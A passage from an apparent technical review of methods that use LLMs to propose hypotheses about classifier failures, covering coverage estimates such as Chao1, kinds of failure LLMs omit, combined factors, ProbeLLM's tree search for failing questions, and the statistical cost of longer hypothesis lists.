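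Evidence from creative tasks also suggests that adding more LLMs helps only up to a point. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) measured how many human answers were similar to an answer from an LLM. Each additional LLM covered fewer human answers that the others had missed, and all the LLMs together still covered fewer than a sample of people did.

For failures, the estimate also depends on what counts as the same hypothesis. For the British prostate cancer data, GPT-4 named eight factors and GPT-3.5 named the same eight plus one more, so the formula gives a total of nine. If two hypotheses match only when they name exactly the same group of patients, the two lists of ten hypotheses share only four, and the formula gives a total of 25. Both figures estimate the number of guesses in the pool that both LLMs draw from, right or wrong. Estimating real failures would require counting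 only hypotheses that pass a test on new data, and nobody has reported which hypotheses on these two lists were true.

A better comparison would be between an LLM's list and one made in a different way, such as by a data-only search. The search is less likely to miss the same failures as the LLM because it doesn't use what the columns mean. If each list had 20 real failures and five were on both, the estimated total would be 80. That estimate would probably still be too low, since both methods find large failures more easily and neither can find a failure that the data don't show.

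### Counting the hypotheses that appear only once

Another approach estimates coverage by comparing many lists from the same LLM. The larger the share of hypotheses that appear only once, the more there probably are left to discover. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces this idea to studies of animal species in the 1940s and 1950s. Statisticians later used it to estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his works.

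The Chao1 estimator turns the idea into a formula. If S is the number of different hypotheses seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimated total is

N = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 20 runs of an LLM produce 40 different hypotheses, of which 12 appear in only one list and six in exactly two. The estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so there are about 12 more to find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to LLMs' answers, gives the second term alone as the total, but that term estimates only the number still unseen.

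The formula gives a minimum. To see why, suppose hypothesis i appears λᵢ times on average, with the actual number varying by chance according to a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of hypotheses that appear zero times, once and twice are

f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ), f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that, apart from chance variation, f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂. The number of unseen hypotheses, f₀, is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂). It equals this estimate only if all the hypotheses are equally likely to appear. The more an LLM favours some hypotheses over others, the further the estimate can fall below the true number.

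A hypothesis that the LLM would never write has λ = 0. It adds one to f₀ but nothing to f₁ or f₂, so it doesn't affect the estimate. "At least 52" would still be true if there were 500. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* makes a similar point, that the estimate covers what one sampling process hasn't produced yet, rather than what every process would miss.

Mistakes in matching hypotheses can push the estimate the other way. Suppose that six of the hypotheses in the example also appeared once in other words, and nobody noticed that the two versions meant the same thing. It would then look as if there were 46 different hypotheses, 18 of which appeared only once. The estimated number unseen would rise from 12 to 27, and the total from 52 to 73.

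The programming problems that d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol show that the estimate can be far too low. If a model keeps repeating the same four outputs, none appears only once, so f₁ is zero and the estimated total is four, although several hundred valid outputs exist. To measure this gap for failure hypotheses, researchers could plant a known number of failures in a classifier and compare that number with the estimate.

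## Which failures go unnamed, and what widens the list?

LLMs leave out some kinds of failure more than others. Experiments with SMART, LADDER and GH-ESD give examples of several kinds they omit. In some cases, researchers got the LLM to propose the missing failures by giving it different information.

### Columns with meaningless names

When Rauba and colleagues hid the column names of the prostate cancer records, SMART found slices with smaller accuracy gaps, though they show these gaps only in a chart and don't report the numbers. The hypotheses also became vaguer. In their printed example with real names, the LLM proposed that predictions would be worse for older patients and for those with low Gleason scores. With the names hidden, it proposed only "feature_0" and "feature_4", without specifying which patients.

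They argue that almost all real datasets have meaningful column names. But many contain a few columns whose names make sense only to the people who built the dataset, like "test" and "group_0" in the student table.

The obvious remedy is for SMART's users to explain the columns in the description they write. The experiment used a deliberately short description, so it can't show how much this would help. A data-only search can still use a column whose meaning nobody knows.

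### Causes that seem implausible

SMART ignores columns that look irrelevant, even when their names are clear, such as favourite colour in the loan data Rauba and colleagues invented. They count this as a strength, but if one of those columns did matter, SMART would miss a real failure.

The feasibility check adds to this risk. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found a 10-point accuracy gap between two storage formats for mammograms. File formats don't cause breast cancer, so if a table contained only technical settings, the check would probably return "no" and SMART would stop there.

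This is an inference, since Rauba and colleagues tested the check only on data with no failures to find. A proper test would scramble the classifier's predictions for people whose favourite colour is green, then count how often SMART finds that group with the check on and off. Until someone does this, a cautious user can leave the check off and also test the columns that the LLM passed over, which in the student example are nine of the 14.

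### Traces of how the data was made

Some failures come from how the data was collected or processed, and these are hard to guess from general knowledge of the subject. LADDER can find such failures if some text contains evidence of them.

The clearest case is the bird classifier that Ghosh and colleagues trained to rely on the positions of two coloured boxes. It averaged 85.6% accuracy on test photos, half of which had randomly placed boxes.

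LADDER's first hypothesis correctly named the boxes' relative position. The other four were about small birds, overlapping boxes, the boxes' position relative to the bird, and birds on branches.

GPT-4o wrote the captions that made this possible. In their main experiments on photos, Ghosh and colleagues used BLIP, an older and smaller model. If the captions had read only "a bird on a branch", LADDER would have had no mention of the boxes to work from. They don't report a run with BLIP's captions on the boxes, but they did compare captioning models on two ordinary tasks. After repair, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% with BLIP's captions and 93.1% with GPT-4o's. For blond hair, it was 88.9% with BLIP's and 90.3% with GPT-4o's. These gains are small, perhaps because any captioning model will mention the sea behind a gull. Detailed captions should matter more for things that most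 descriptions leave out.

Replacing human text with generated text can also lose information. On chest X-rays, LADDER worked better with real radiology reports than with descriptions from AI models trained to read X-rays. On ordinary photos, descriptions from a general model did about as well as captions.

For the mammograms, the trace was in the records stored with each image, and GPT-4o used them to suggest age and storage format. The records had 13 fields for each patient, including the hospital, the machine, whether she had a breast implant, and three technical settings.

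The records contributed more to this result than the LLM did. There were only 13 fields, so a search using the data alone could have tested each one separately and would probably have found the 19.5-point gap for age. Ghosh and colleagues don't compare the LLM with such a search. They also don't report whether the format itself matters or only indicates which machine or hospital produced the image. A developer could still use the idea with little effort by adding every available technical field to the table before looking for failures.

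### Patterns that the task doesn't suggest

Looking at the images can also reveal failures that an LLM wouldn't think of. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of detector errors, adding hypotheses from image captions raised GH-ESD's Precision@10 from 0.62 to 0.73, although those hypotheses scored only 0.21 on their own.

To see how much the captions added, suppose that each failure is simply found or missed, and that the captions are equally likely to reveal a failure whether or not the LLM has already guessed it. The combined score would then be

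0.62 + (1 − 0.62) × 0.21 ≈ 0.70

The actual score was slightly higher, so the captions seem to have helped at least as much with failures the LLM had missed as with the rest. But with only 21 failures, the difference between 0.70 and 0.73 means little, and adding hypotheses of any kind tends to raise Precision@10.

Rare failures don't seem to be harder to name than common ones. GH-ESD's average score was 0.72 on the six failures with fewer than 100 examples each, and 0.73 on the other 15. An LLM can write "a watch that looks like a clock" whether the dataset contains 25 such watches or 2,500.

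GH-ESD did worse on mistakes involving an object in an unusual state. For cars with open doors that detectors mistook for trucks, the best hypothesis was "Freight cars that look like a truck", which scored 0.4. The hypotheses about dumpsters and trailers that resemble trucks did much better. An LLM asked what might be confused with a truck seems to propose other large, boxy things rather than an ordinary car with its doors open.

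GH-ESD scored 0.79 on objects that the detectors missed and 0.64 on objects that they wrongly reported. HiBug2 also scored higher on missed objects, with 0.72 against 0.51. It is easier to guess why a detector misses an umbrella, which only requires imagining umbrellas in different conditions, than to guess what it will mistake for one, which requires considering everything else.

In the benchmark for models that trace outlines, GH-ESD missed one of the 21 failures, surfboards on land. The experts said the model failed there because it expected to see water. This is the same kind of failure as waterbirds on land, which GH-ESD found easily after the prompt mentioned the backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the LLM never suggested the surfboard failure or a later step removed it.

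### Combinations of factors

LLMs should be most useful for failures that involve several conditions at once, because a full search would have to test so many combinations. Yet SMART's LLMs rarely propose such failures. Of the 30 hypotheses that Rauba and colleagues print about prostate cancer patients and students, only one combines factors, even though the prompt allows "any combination" of characteristics.

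Testing factors one at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when they combine. Suppose a classifier has a 30% error rate for patients over 75 on hormone therapy and a 10% error rate for everyone else. If 20% of patients are over 75 and, independently, 20% are on hormone therapy, then 4% are in both groups. The error rate is 10.8% overall and 14% among all patients over 75. Testing age alone would therefore show a gap of about three points from the overall rate, while testing the combination would show a gap of about 19.

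SMART's fitted cut-points don't solve this, because the decision tree uses only the columns named in one hypothesis. A user could require every hypothesis to name at least two columns. The LLM would probably comply, since nearly all its slices involved age when Rauba and colleagues required them to, but whether it would choose good pairs is unknown.

Another option is to let the LLM choose the columns and then search all their combinations. With 12 columns of four values each, there are 66 pairs of columns and 1,056 slices with two conditions. If the LLM picks five columns, there are 10 pairs and 160 slices. This takes far fewer tests, but it misses any combination that includes a column the LLM left out. HiBug and HiBug2 work roughly this way with images. HiBug2, which chooses its attributes after looking at the images, did much better on the detector benchmark.

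Another weakness of combining image tags is that the tags don't record how objects relate to each other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bicycle partly hidden by a person. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" also fit a picture in which a car hides the bicycle and a person stands nearby. In a sentence, an LLM can specify which object hides the other, so LLMs are well suited to describing such relationships, even if they seldom combine the columns of a table.

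None of these papers reports the effect of adding an LLM's hypotheses to the results of a separate data-only search. The detector benchmark would be convenient for trying this, although GH-ESD's list alone covered all but two of the benchmark's failures.

### Failures with no short description

Some errors share a cause that can't be described briefly in terms of the table's columns. A simple classifier such as logistic regression predicts that a patient will die if the weighted total of the patient's features is high enough. It will often be wrong about patients whose totals are close to the cut-off. Some of them may be old with mild cancer and others younger with advanced cancer. The phrase "patients with a borderline total" identifies them only if the total is available, and an LLM reading column names can't compute it. The easiest remedy is to add the classifier's confidence to the table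 as a column.

Other failures may not belong to any group. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from language models and grouped them by similarity. In one comparison of five models, 32% to 51% of each model's wrong answers didn't fit any group. Some may have been isolated mistakes, and others may have shared a cause that the grouping method couldn't detect. A list of failure hypotheses would leave out both kinds.

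### Asking for more hypotheses

A user can also show the same LLM its earlier answers and ask for more. When Kirsten and colleagues did this while asking for well-known people, the number of different names nearly tripled. On long lists, though, even the strongest LLMs in the HypoSpace study began to repeat themselves.

Pooling the lists of several LLMs should also cover more failures. If two LLMs each found 62% of the failures and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 86%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.26, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between different LLM families, they would find about 79%. That correlation comes from judgements about false statements, so it may not apply to failure hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues ran GH-ESD with three LLMs but report only separate scores, not one for the pooled lists.

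One can also ask the LLM for unlikely hypotheses, for instance by having it attach a probability to each one and keeping those with low probabilities. The papers on SMART, LADDER and GH-ESD don't try this. As with the unusual fruits, many LLMs might give the same unusual answers. An unusual hypothesis is also less likely to be right, if the usual ones are usual for good reasons. In the earlier example of 100 groups, ten unconventional hypotheses with a 5% chance each of being right would include 0.5 real failures on average, compared with three for the ten conventional ones.

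### Tree search

Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM goes further by adapting its requests to the failures already found. It tests language models, so a failure is a wrong answer, and it uses only questions whose answers can be checked. It starts with benchmark questions that the model under test got wrong. An LLM then writes new questions based on these, using web searches and Python code to work out the correct answers.

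Each new question branches off from an earlier one, forming a tree. In the search's "Micro" mode, the LLM changes details of a question, such as a name or a number, to test whether the model keeps failing. In its "Macro" mode, the program clusters all the questions so far, shows the LLM the most central question from each cluster, and asks for a question on a different topic.

To decide where to continue, the program gives each branch v a score:

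score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of questions that the search has generated from v, E(v) is how many of them the model got wrong, and u is the question that v branched off from. The first term favours branches with a high failure rate, the second favours branches that the search has hardly explored, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose β is 1 and the search has generated 12 questions from u. The model got six of the ten questions in one branch wrong, so that branch scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10. It got both questions in another branch right, so that branch scores 0 + 1.11 = 1.11, and the search tries it next.

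Finally, the program groups similar failures. An LLM describes each group after comparing typical failures with similar questions that the model answered correctly. The table shows how many groups Huang and colleagues found among the failures from five existing benchmarks and among those from ProbeLLM. Each failure count is the number of groups multiplied by their average size.

| Model under test | Groups from benchmarks | Failures in them | Groups from ProbeLLM | Failures in them |
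|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

ProbeLLM found 2.5 to 5.5 times as many groups of failures, without needing many more individual failures. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and regrouped them, few groups contained failures from both. Each test question cost less than ten cents.

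The number of groups probably overstates the variety. Micro mode produces many similar versions of one question, so each question the search explores in detail can become a small group of its own, and two such groups might reflect the same weakness. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found the groups coherent and useful, but coherent, useful groups can still duplicate one another. Their main experiments also don't include a version without Macro mode, so they don't show how much variety comes from asking for different topics.

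The method is hard to apply to classifiers for tabular data, because an LLM can't invent a patient and determine whether that patient would have died. It would suit text classifiers better, since an LLM can write a new review and label it positive or negative. For images, the system would have to generate or retrieve pictures and check their labels. Macro mode's request is easier to reuse. A program could show the LLM one hypothesis from each group so far and ask for something different, which would take a shorter prompt than listing every earlier hypothesis.

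### Human contributors

Zhang and colleagues write that people should be more involved in finding failures. They built an interactive version of GH-ESD, in which the user discusses possible failures with an LLM, chooses which to test, and sees a chart of accuracy against the matching score. They don't measure whether people using it find more failures than the automatic version does.

Ghosh and colleagues instead keep people out of the discovery stage to avoid adding human bias, and ask experts such as clinicians to check the findings before anyone repairs the classifier. This seems backwards. If a person proposes a failure out of prejudice, testing it on the data can refute it, and only one test is wasted. An expert who sees only the finished list can remove false findings but will find it hard to notice what is missing.

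The most useful contributors may be those who know how the data was made. A hospital's data manager might remember that one clinic changed its forms in August, which no LLM could learn from the column names. It would be sensible to collect people's suggestions before showing them the LLM's list, so that they don't just add variations on it.

### What a longer list costs

Every added hypothesis is another test, so a strict correction for multiple testing makes each real failure harder to confirm. The table combines two earlier examples. It assumes the 100 groups described above, tested starting with the most likely, and that each real failure is a slice of 200 points with a 17% error rate, compared with 10% overall.

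| Hypotheses tested | Real failures among them | Chance of detecting each | Failures detected on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 53% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 45% | 3.4 |

Hypotheses with only a 5% chance of being right are worth testing here, because the threshold for each test rises slowly as the list grows. But doubling the list from 10 to 20 gains almost nothing, and the benefit disappears if the added hypotheses are much less likely than that to be right, as most of the 4,064 slices in a full search would be.

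Testers can favor the LLM's hypotheses without ignoring the rest, for example by allowing a 4% chance of a false alarm among the LLM's ten hypotheses and a 1% chance among all the slices in a full search. If the LLM names the failure, the chance of detecting it through the list falls from 67% to 60%. If the LLM doesn't name it, the chance of detecting it rises from zero to 15%. The loss is reasonable in exchange for some protection against failures the LLM misses.

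Images add computing time. At the speed of GH-ESD's matching model, checking 100 hypotheses once against each of 12,000 images would take a little over three hours, while checking HiBug2's 3,666 combinations against the same images would take about five days.

Methods that respond to earlier results, such as tree search or a person working through GH-ESD's charts, also need new data for the final test. ProbeLLM can write new questions for a few cents each, but a hospital with 2,000 patient records has to set some aside before the search begins, which leaves fewer for finding failures.
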